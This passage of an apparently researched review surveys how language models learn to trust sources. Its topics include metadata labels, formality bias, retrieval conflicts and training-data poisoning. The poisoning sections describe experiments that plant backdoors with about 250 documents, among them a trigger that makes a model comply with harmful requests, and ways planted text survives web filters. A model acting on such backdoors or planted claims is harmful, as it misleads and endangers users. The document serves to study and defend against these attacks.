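In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) traced this failure to rounding. Pages with low scores had already been removed from the dataset, so rounding to whole numbers left only three levels of quality. They tried scores about ten times finer and compared a fixed list of topics with free-form descriptions written by a language model. The table shows average results on nine tests after 100 billion tokens of training, with five examples in the prompt.

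| Information before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6% |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |
| Five new tokens with no content | 47.1% |

With the fine scores, as with web addresses, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final result. Using scores and addresses together brought no further gain. The benefit seems to depend more on how detailed the labels are than on whether they state quality, since free-form topic descriptions did as well as fine quality scores. Five tokens with no content also recovered part of the benefit, apparently because the model learned to use them to store information about each document, including its quality.

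#### A cost on short prompts

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that labels can also do harm. They trained models on sentences from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. In half the training data, labels before each sentence revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. The researchers then gave each model the start of a sentence without labels and checked whether it finished the sentence grammatically.

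| Choices revealed in training | First 5 tokens given | First 10 | First 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when they saw only five tokens, but with longer prompts they matched or outperformed the model trained without labels. After five tokens, probes found almost no information about which rules were in use in the internal activity of the models trained with detailed labels, but did find it in the model trained without labels. The labels had apparently reduced the pressure to work out the grammar from the sentence itself.

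This may be why web addresses helped in Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's tests only when the prompt contained examples. A model trained on text with addresses might also be worse at recognising what kind of source wrote a short, unlabelled passage, though nobody has shown this for real text.

### Faster learning is not better judgement

These results show that labels help models learn from mixed data, but not that models use the labels to decide what is true. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the model did just as well (56.7%). It could no longer tell from a name like "wikipedia.org" that a site was an encyclopaedia, only which documents came from the same site.

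Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn to prioritise useful sources, which would be a step towards learning which ones to trust. Or the labels may help the model organise what it reads without it learning which groups are better.

Labels can lower a model's loss without bringing it closer to the truth. Suppose half the documents about a disputed fact come from a site that gives the true answer 90% of the time, and half from a site that gives it 10% of the time. Without labels, the best prediction is 50% for each answer, with an average loss of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. With labels, the best prediction is 90% for one site and 10% for the other, and the loss falls to

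−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33.

The loss has halved, but the model has learned only what each site tends to publish. Judging the sites' reliability requires this, along with other evidence of which site is right.

One of Gao and colleagues' ten tests was TruthfulQA, where training with domain names raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. However, training on 80 billion more tokens without domain names and filtering the data for quality each raised it to 37.8%. The gain therefore gives little reason to think that source labels have a special effect on truthfulness.

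Web addresses in the prompt also affected their model's scores. On one test of common sense, without solved examples, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" also raised scores on several tests. The model had evidently learned which kinds of text go with which kinds of address, but anyone can type a respectable-looking address.

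### Do truthful writers have something in common?

Even without labels, a model may be able to group sources by how they write and what they say. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this is how models come to distinguish truth from falsehood. No writer is right about everything, but those who are right about medicine may share features with those who are right about economics, such as a formal style or agreement on well-established facts. A model could learn these features as a single "truthful persona". When a text seems to come from such a writer, the model would then predict true statements, even on subjects it has never seen that writer discuss.

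To check this, they fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chat model, on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The questions are about unrelated myths, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality should not help with a question about the climate. They also tested the models on 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

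| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| General trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The model improved greatly on TruthfulQA, and fine-tuning on only a fifth of the questions worked about as well. The model also improved on categories of question that the researchers had left out of its fine-tuning. The model seems unlikely to have learned so many new facts from so few examples, so the fine-tuning probably changed which of its existing answers it gave.

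On the other collection, though, true answers raised the score by only about five percentage points, well within the margin of error of more than ten points. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned some of the clues in TruthfulQA's wording. False answers had a clearer effect on the other collection, lowering the score by more than 23 points.

#### An artificial world with liars

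Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems written by invented sources, to find out what kind of training data produces a truthful persona. Each operation had a true and a false meaning. For example, combining 3 and 2 might give 5 under one meaning and 1 under the other. In the main version, two sources used the true meaning of all four operations at least 80% of the time, and a third used it at most 20% of the time. The training data also included other sources that used only three of the operations.

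One of these further sources was usually truthful about its three operations. The models predicted that it would also be truthful about the fourth, and that a source that was usually wrong would continue to be wrong. In a second version, each of the three main sources was truthful about only two operations, with little overlap between them. The models then tended to predict false answers for the same truthful source, because the main source most similar to it was wrong about the fourth operation.

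The experimenters randomly chose which meaning of each operation counted as true. A model could therefore learn from the data that the sources fell into two groups, but not which group was right. This fits the fine-tuning results, where a few hundred examples were enough to push Alpaca towards either true or false answers. Probes of the small models also recovered both the true and the false answer to an arithmetic problem, whichever kind of source the prompt named, as if the models computed both and then selected one.

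A special token identified every source in the artificial world, which made it simpler than real text. Joshi and colleagues also caution that they don't know which features real models use to group truthful writers, or whether those features are spurious.

### The preference for formal text

Formality is probably one of those features. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of facts about each, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. They presented each set in a different style. For example, Olivia Hamilton might be born in Nanjing in 2012 in a newspaper-style text and in Paris in 1803 in a novel-style text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on equal amounts of both styles and measured how often it gave the facts from one style a higher probability. A model with no preference would do so about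 50% of the time.

| Comparison | Facts from the first style preferred |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference was moderate and varied by type of fact. When newspapers were compared with novels, the preference for newspapers was 80.1% for birth dates and 55.0% for employers. The model still preferred the newspaper's facts when the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, so the preference didn't arise merely because the test sentences were formal.

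The preference for newspapers over social media was stronger in larger Pythia models. At 6.9 billion parameters it was 77.3%, compared with 60.7% for the similarly sized Llama 2, so other differences between model families also matter. Two Chinese models had similar preferences when tested in Chinese.

Li and colleagues think models come to favour styles whose claims tend to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, whose names could have no reputation from pretraining. The two groups gave conflicting facts about some invented people, and additional neutral texts supported one group more often than the other. After training, the model favoured the better-supported group even on people for whom there were no additional texts. When both groups had equal support, its preference was close to 50%. The researchers could also neutralise or reverse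 preferences from pretraining by changing which kind of text had more support.

This is close to the ideal calculation at the start, with majority agreement as the check. It works when most of the other texts are right, but not when most repeat a myth. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead a model about which sources to trust.

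Trust can also rest on a spurious correlation. Formal, correctly spelled text may be more accurate on average, but its style isn't what makes it accurate. A model that relies on style will give too much weight to a hoax written like a news report and too little to a correct post full of spelling mistakes. Li and colleagues found that larger models in the Pythia family have a stronger preference for formal text. If this is true of models generally, larger ones may be more prone to this error. Style may also be becoming a less reliable cue, because anyone can now use a language model to write polished text in support of any claim.

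Models also prefer some real news outlets to others, and it is harder to tell why. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared the models' rankings of outlets with how often large text collections mention each outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the rankings, but they came from public collections because the developers had not released the models' training data.

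## Does false text matter less as the training set grows?

According to the dilution argument, a large training set might protect a model even if the model can't distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. Suppose someone publishes 250 false documents. They make up 0.025% of a training set of a million documents, but only 0.000025% of a set of a billion. Developers train larger models on more text, so if the number of false documents stays the same, each generation of models should be less affected than the last.

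Its weakness is that most of a training set has nothing to do with any particular claim. What a model learns about a disputed claim depends on the proportions among the documents that address it, and a billion pages about other subjects don't change those. Here is what happens to 250 false documents when the rest of the web grows tenfold:

| Documents about the question | False share now | False share after tenfold growth |
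|---|---|---|
| 250 false, 10,000 true | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| 250 false, 50 true | 83% | 33% |
| 250 false, none true | 100% | 100% |

The first row might represent the date of Waterloo, and the second the birth year of a minor composer. In the third row, nothing dilutes the false text.

### When no other text disagrees

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the dilution argument in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, which are behaviours a model shows only when its prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. They used poisoned documents, which are placed in training data to change what a model learns. These documents taught models to write gibberish after the trigger and to behave normally otherwise.

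The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, so the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

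The backdoor's effect was measured as the rise in perplexity of a model's output when the trigger was present. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor also began working at a similar stage of training in large and small models.

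The number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share in other settings too. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on whether the fine-tuning attack worked.

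These experiments belong in the third row of the table. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so any amount of it fits "write normally" and "write normally except after the trigger" equally well. A false date for Waterloo is different because thousands of other pages give the right one, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents could outweigh them.

When Souly and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model for at least 1,700 more steps on only clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, even though the clean text didn't contradict it. They didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. They also studied only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more poisoned documents.

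### Planting a false fact

In medicine, training sets contain a large amount of correct text alongside any planted falsehoods. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation written by a language model. Replacing just 0.001% of the tokens made models more likely to spread medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, or one million tokens out of 100 billion, "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

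The increase is small, and these models had at most 4 billion parameters. The experiment also doesn't test dilution directly, since that would require holding the 2,000 articles fixed while varying the amount of other text. But it shows that a tiny share of false text can have a measurable effect without a trigger. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

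Models are probably easier to mislead about some medical subjects than others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts how often The Pile mentions various medical concepts. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of specific medications are among the rarest. Much less text would therefore contradict the same 2,000 articles if they were about one little-known drug.

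Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked at how the number of documents needed depends on what a model already knows. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on imitation news articles, academic papers and textbooks that treated the claim as established, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were technical and sounded plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

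The model typically began to give answers that fitted the false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, the plausible claims were well established in ordinary questioning, but the absurd ones kept gaining from more documents, up to the maximum of 40,000. On most of the tests, the probability that the original model gave to the false version accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the model took up the claim. A model's earlier training therefore offers some protection, especially where it most clearly contradicts the claim.

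The source of a claim mattered less than one might expect from Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with tags. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, the effect did not change. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened it somewhat. Stating the claim directly and making the documents agree with one another helped most.

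After a point, training on more documents per false fact increases belief only slightly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts at once. The model believed 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Slocum and colleagues found much higher rates, but they used a larger model, far more documents per claim and a different test of belief.

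When true and false versions of a claim compete directly, their proportions matter, which is consistent with the table at the start. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining language models on paired true and false claims and varied the share that was false. When that share was between 50% and 100%, over 55% of the models' answers flipped from true to false. The flips came abruptly. A model that always gives its most probable answer could behave this way, because a small change in the probabilities can change which answer is most probable.

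### Are larger models affected more or less?

Souly and colleagues varied model size and the amount of clean text together, so their effects could have cancelled out. Larger models generally need fewer examples to learn something, which may have offset the dilution of the poisoned text. Souly and colleagues cite Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), a model with 72 billion parameters learned hidden harmful behaviours from mildly poisoned data much more easily than one with 1.5 billion.

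In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted opinions that needed no trigger, such as that Citroën makes better cars than Renault. They trained models of five sizes, each on about 40 tokens per parameter. Planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training data. They then compared how often each model preferred the planted answer with how often a model of the same size trained without the planted text did.

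When planted text is a fixed share of the training set, a larger model is also trained on more of it. To test whether clean text dilutes the effect of planted text, we need to compare models trained on about the same amount of planted text but different amounts of clean text. Multiplying each model's share of planted text by the size of its training set gives four such pairs. In each pair, the larger model was trained on nine to eleven times as much clean text as the smaller one.

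| Planted text | Smaller model | Rise in preference | Larger model | Rise in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million tokens | 65M | 9.5 points | 709M | 11.1 points |
| 0.5–0.6 million | 150M | 16.0 points | 1.3B | 11.2 points |
| 2.6–2.8 million | 65M | 18.6 points | 709M | 17.6 points |
| 5–6 million | 150M | 20.1 points | 1.3B | 18.7 points |

The extra clean text made a clear difference only in the second pair. The last two pairs are less informative, because the effect seems to level off at about 20 points regardless of model size. Still, a roughly tenfold increase in clean text did not come close to reducing the effect tenfold. This may be partly because few web pages argue that Citroëns are worse than Renaults, so little of the clean text was relevant.

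Larger models did lose more of the effect during later fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned all the models on the same ordinary instructions and conversations, with no planted text. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the 709-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models kept less than 15%. But Souly and colleagues cite work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. The two findings are hard to compare because Hubinger and colleagues introduced their backdoors after pretraining, and 1.3 billion parameters is small by current standards.

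The effect of size can also depend on how one tests whether a model has learned a false statement. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. When they directly compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals, every model, whatever its size, gave the false one a higher probability at least 95.8% of the time.

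The same models then answered questions in a guessing game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven questions of the form "Is the capital one of these four cities?" The models chose the false capital much less often in this game. They still chose it more often than models trained on true statements did, by 14.4 percentage points for the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 4.0 for the 1.5-billion version and 3.1 for the 3-billion version.

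The pattern was less regular across model families, with an increase of 10.3 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 1.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Within Qwen2.5, though, the larger models seem to have learned to recite the false sentence without fully adopting what it implies. Accuracy in the game still fell in all eight models, by between 3.3 and 26.4 points, partly because the program picked cities that were neither the true capital nor the planted one. This could happen when a model answered some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin.

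### What data cleaning removes

Before training on web text, developers usually remove duplicate pages, filter out poor ones and give more weight to sources they consider good. Each step removes some errors and leaves others.

Deduplication removes extra copies of identical or nearly identical pages. Suppose a hundred websites carry the same page with the wrong birth year for a composer, and three other pages independently give the right one. Deduplication leaves one wrong page and three right ones, so the share of wrong pages falls from 97% to 25%. But if each of the hundred websites put the information in its own words, deduplication removes none of them and the share stays at 97%.

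Removing exact copies may also do little against a plausible false claim. Slocum and colleagues cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 but kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model trained on each document many times. This instilled the plausible claims about as well, though belief in one of the absurd claims fell from 80% to 50%. A small set of differently worded documents can therefore be enough to instill a claim if training repeats them, and developers often repeat text that they consider valuable.

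Some filters use simple rules to discard pages with odd symbols, too much repetition or very little text. Others check a page's language or estimate how closely it resembles good writing. These filters are effective against garbled text, but they don't check a page's claims against anything else, so a well-written falsehood can pass.

Graf and colleagues tested one such system. They planted text in the comment sections of saved web pages and ran the pages through the public filters used to prepare data for OLMo 3. Of the pages where the planted comment survived the conversion to plain text, 5.5% passed all the filters. Pages with their original, harmless comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters rejected most of these pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text. Deduplication made no further difference.

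A filter could look for particular false claims instead, but it would have to recognise them in every form. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action over fires, but only 24 were charged with lighting fires deliberately. After training on the posts, models said in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with one of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183.

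Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately, to find out which part of the posts was responsible. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but described it as "arrests for arson" led models to assert arson arrests in 58.3% of answers. No answers asserted arson arrests when the passages gave the false number, 183, but described the charges correctly. A filter that removed text containing 183 would therefore have kept the more damaging passages. The test covers one news story and one model, but the problem seems likely to be common, since many false stories contain accurate figures.

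Weighting sources by quality can help where filters don't. Suppose 250 web pages give a false answer and 50 encyclopaedia articles give the true one. If training goes through the encyclopaedia five times and the web pages once, each answer appears 250 times and the false share falls from 83% to 50%. But any mistake in the encyclopaedia is also repeated five times, and it can be hard to decide which sources deserve the extra weight. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues divide The Pile into collections with some form of careful review, such as PubMed and court opinions, and open ones, such as general web pages. They count Wikipedia as reviewed, but note that vandalism of its less popular articles may go unnoticed.

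Copied and coordinated errors are the hardest to remove because each document can look normal on its own. If a group publishes the same false claim on many sites in different words, the pages aren't duplicates, they may be well written, and they seem to confirm each other. Training won't necessarily remove the claim either, since Krestnikov's models learned one consistent false rule as readily as the true one. The best evidence of coordination may lie outside the text. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main page, being more cautious about pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls to flag newly added text. These steps could catch a coordinated campaign, but they would miss an error that many honest writers took from the same encyclopaedia.

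Developers can also leave the training data as it is and check the model's output. Alber and colleagues compared medical statements in models' output with a database of known medical relationships, and caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports 81.3% precision for this check, so nearly one in five flagged passages was harmless. The method doesn't depend on how many false documents a model was trained on, but it needs a trustworthy database, which most subjects lack.

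### Training on text written by models

Other language models wrote a growing share of the text available for training. Some of it comes from the web, and some from developers who have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether such rewriting removes planted text. Rewriting removed planted text that doesn't read like ordinary writing, such as gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Deduplication could also miss the connection between a rewritten page and the original, because their text no longer matches.

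Further problems arise when each model learns from the previous model's output. In the simplest version, which involves no language, we draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fit a new bell curve to them by calculating their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of spread). We then discard the numbers, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat.

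The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because the mean of a sample lies closer to the sample's own points than the true mean does. With n points, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. After 100 rounds of 100 points, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/100)^100 ≈ 0.37,

or 37% of the original. The usual correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, keeps the average from falling, but only because a few runs end up with a very large spread. A typical run still ends with about 36%.

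The mean also drifts. After 100 rounds, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from where it started. The final curve is therefore narrower than the true one and centred in the wrong place, and later rounds could not correct it because the original data are gone. Researchers call this model collapse. For a language model, the values lost from the edges of the curve would correspond to rare facts and unusual ways of writing.

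Keeping the old data almost eliminates the problem in this simple example. Suppose in every round we add the 100 new numbers to all the earlier ones, including the original sample, and fit the curve to the whole collection. The k-th fit uses 100k points and multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100k²). These factors approach one so quickly that the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original. The mean typically drifts by about 0.13 standard deviations, mostly because of the first sample. The web is probably closer to this case than to the first, since old pages mostly remain available when new ones appear.

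The loss of variance also shrinks as the training set grows, because it comes from random sampling. With 10,000 points in each round instead of 100, replacing the data 100 times leaves 99% of the expected variance.

Consistent errors don't shrink in this way. The model in the earlier example repeats the myth about broken mirrors every time because 60% of the passages mention bad luck. If its output doubles the number of passages, the myth's share rises to 80%, even though all the original passages are still there. The share would still be 80% if the original collection and the model's output were both twice as large. The same process can favour the truth, since newer models repeat fewer common misconceptions than the web does. If the model always gave the true answer instead, its passages would reduce the myth's share from 60% to 30%.

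## Which sources do models believe when they read documents or search the web?

A chatbot with web search can use pages that appeared after its training ended. When a user asks a question, a program turns it into a search query, fetches some pages and copies passages from them into the prompt. The model then predicts an answer from the question and the passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so a false page affects an answer only if the search finds it, whereas a poisoned document in the training data can affect any answer.

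A knowledge conflict arises when the passages a model reads contradict each other or what the model learned in training. The model should ignore a passage that gives the capital of France as Lyon, but it should accept one reporting that Britain has a new prime minister, because what it learned in training is probably out of date. A model that always relied on its training, or always on the passage, would get one of these wrong. When two passages disagree about something the model never learned, it has little besides their sources to judge them by.

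### How models rank sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated this last case by inventing both the facts and the sources. They made 7,440 pairs of descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. The two descriptions in each pair were equally plausible and differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. They presented each description as a table, so that writing style could not influence the model, and credited it to a made-up government agency, newspaper (such as the "Melvidra News Press"), private individual or social media user (such as "@GrantedMortal7505").

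They gave these conflicts to 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and asked each to choose between the two answers, A and B. To measure the effect of the sources, they compared the probability of A with and without them:

preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources).

If a model gives A a probability of 50% when the tables have no sources, and 60% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

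All 13 models preferred a table with any kind of source to one marked "No source available". The overall order was government, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and 11 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Each model's rankings were also consistent, so one that preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to individuals always preferred governments to individuals. Models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

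The newspapers did not exist, so the models were responding only to newspaper-like names, much as Gao and colleagues' model responded to invented web addresses.

Nothing in these prompts showed which table was right, so the best answer would be "Can't be answered". When the researchers added that option, most models gave it a low probability. Larger models did better in three of the four families. Without sources, the option's average probability rose from 1.3% in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 20.0% in the 27-billion one, and from 2.9% in the 3-billion Llama model to 43.9% in the 70-billion one. In Qwen2.5 it rose from 2.0% at 7 billion to 59.4% at 32 billion, then fell to 29.8% at 72 billion. OLMo 2 almost never chose the option at any size.

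#### Asking a model which source it trusts

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, without any conflicting facts. They compared the answers with how each of the 13 models behaved when facts did conflict, across 15 kinds of contrast between sources, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model stated the same preference it had shown in the conflicts, but significantly more strongly. In 38 cases, about a fifth, it stated the opposite preference. For example, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B sided with younger people over older ones in the conflicts, and both favoured older people when asked directly.

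The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their behaviour. A developer who checked a chatbot's judgement of sources only by asking about it would therefore overestimate how closely its behaviour matches that of other models.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

Several weak sources can outweigh a stronger one, but copies of a single source should not. Suppose a government register is right 80% of the time, social media users are right 60% of the time, and a question has two possible answers. The register's answer has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, and each independent user who gives the other answer contributes odds of 1.5 to 1. Two such users together contribute 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, so the register's answer is still more likely. Four contribute about 5.1 to 1, which makes their answer more likely. One user who posts the same answer four times still contributes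 only 1.5 to 1.

Schuster and colleagues tested this by giving models one government table and a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The last column shows how far, on average, each version moved the models from their original preference.

| Support for the social media claim | How the prompt showed it | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two different users | Two identical tables | 33.9 points |
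| Two different users | One table crediting both | 6.2 points |
| One user | The same table twice | 30.0 points |

The first two rows contain the same evidence and should have had the same effect, but the models stayed with the government when one table credited both users, and all 13 switched to social media when the table appeared twice. Repeating one user's table had almost as much effect as adding a second user. The number of copies mattered far more than the number of people behind them, and even the 72-billion-parameter model made this mistake.

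When a table with no source was repeated, the models usually believed it over a table that had a source. The researchers compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it before. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

#### Training a model to ignore copies

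They had more success with fine-tuning. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, kept one fixed as a teacher and trained the other as a student. Each training example had two versions, a prompt U with two conflicting tables and a prompt R in which one of the tables appeared twice. The student had to match the teacher's answer to U in both cases:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × D(teacher on U, student on R).

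D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term keeps the model's existing preferences between sources, and the second penalises any change caused by repetition.

The student trained on conflicts between newspapers and private individuals and was tested on conflicts between governments and social media users, so it could not just memorise which kind of source to pick. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition in the test conflicts from 33.2 points to 7.2 and raised the preference for government sources from 3.4 points to 9.1. When a government source conflicted with a table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, but the preference for the government also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

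This is promising, but the researchers tried it on only one small model. As they point out, a program could have deleted the duplicate table instead, though deduplication misses reworded claims. The training also preserves the model's original ranking of sources, even if that ranking is wrong. The whole study used forced choices without step-by-step reasoning, so a current chatbot that reasons about its search results might behave differently.

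### The wording of a claim

The person asking the question can also introduce a false claim. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) contradicted each of 3,462 facts in 19 ways and analyzed the responses of 16 models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. After contradicting a fact, they asked the model two questions, such as whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. They counted the model as following the false claim only if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one, in this example by saying yes to London and no to Paris. They excluded facts the model had not known beforehand.

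Citing an authority ("According to the World Factbook, ...") made a claim significantly more persuasive than average, consistent with the preference for institutions. So did a formal tone, an emotional appeal and a command such as "Remember that London is the capital of France". Talking to the model as if to a child ("Okay sweetie") also worked unusually well. Claims were less persuasive when the user hedged them with "might", phrased them as questions or presented them as a brother's opinion. Expressing strong certainty with a word like "definitely" had no significant effect.

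Some of these results are reasonable. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also made models follow the claim more often, but a model that answers within the supposition hasn't necessarily been misled. A difference between "Remember that" and a plain statement is harder to defend, since neither gives evidence.

Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones, but the chat versions of Qwen3 followed them often at every size. Du and colleagues speculate that larger models resist because they have stored more knowledge. Since every claim in the test was false, the results do not show whether larger models would also be slower to accept a true correction.

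### Choosing between memory and document

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked inside four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for whatever makes them choose memory or document. They gave each model a set of questions twice, once alone and once after a passage with a false answer. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each prompt and picked the layer where the two averages differed most in direction. Subtracting one average from the other gives

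v = average activity (question alone) − average activity (with false passage).

While the model answered new questions, the researchers added α × v to its activations at that layer. A positive α should push the model towards answering from memory, and a negative α towards answering from the document.

Pushing the models along this direction made them answer from memory more often, and pushing them the opposite way made them answer from the document more often. On a test in which passages contradict known facts, the first push raised the share of answers from memory from 32.8% to 80.9% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the second raised the share from the document from 52.6% to 65.4%. The effects on Llama 3.1 8B were smaller, with answers from memory rising from 33.7% to 56.8% and answers from the document from 49.4% to 55.5%. Control directions, made by dividing the prompts at random,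 had almost no effect. The direction also worked on other kinds of fact and other test collections, although in one collection it raised Llama's answers from memory by only about three percentage points.

Without intervention, the models' choices followed a sensible pattern. Llama relied on the document more where its own knowledge was presumably weaker, taking its answer from the document in 45.8% of easy questions and 64.2% of hard ones. Stronger support in the prompt also raised the share of document-based answers, from 49.4% at the lowest of four levels to 73.5% at the highest. Because the passage in this test was false, stronger support led to more errors.

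The direction controls how much the model relies on the prompt, regardless of which answer is true. One of the later tests supplied deliberately false documents and gave credit for answers that followed them. On that test, a push towards the document raised Llama's score from 62% to 82%. The same setting would make a chatbot easier to mislead with a false web page. Even without a conflict, a push either way lowered accuracy on questions that Llama had always answered correctly, to between 80.8% and 98.0% depending on the test.

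The direction may not be specific to conflicts either. Lou and colleagues also built directions from passages that agreed with the model or were irrelevant, and these pointed almost the same way but had weaker effects. The researchers describe their direction as a useful control, not a complete account of how models choose.

### Two audits of chatbots

In live chatbots, several of these influences act at once, and the model sees only the pages that the search engine returns. Two audits by research groups with some members in common give very different impressions of the result.

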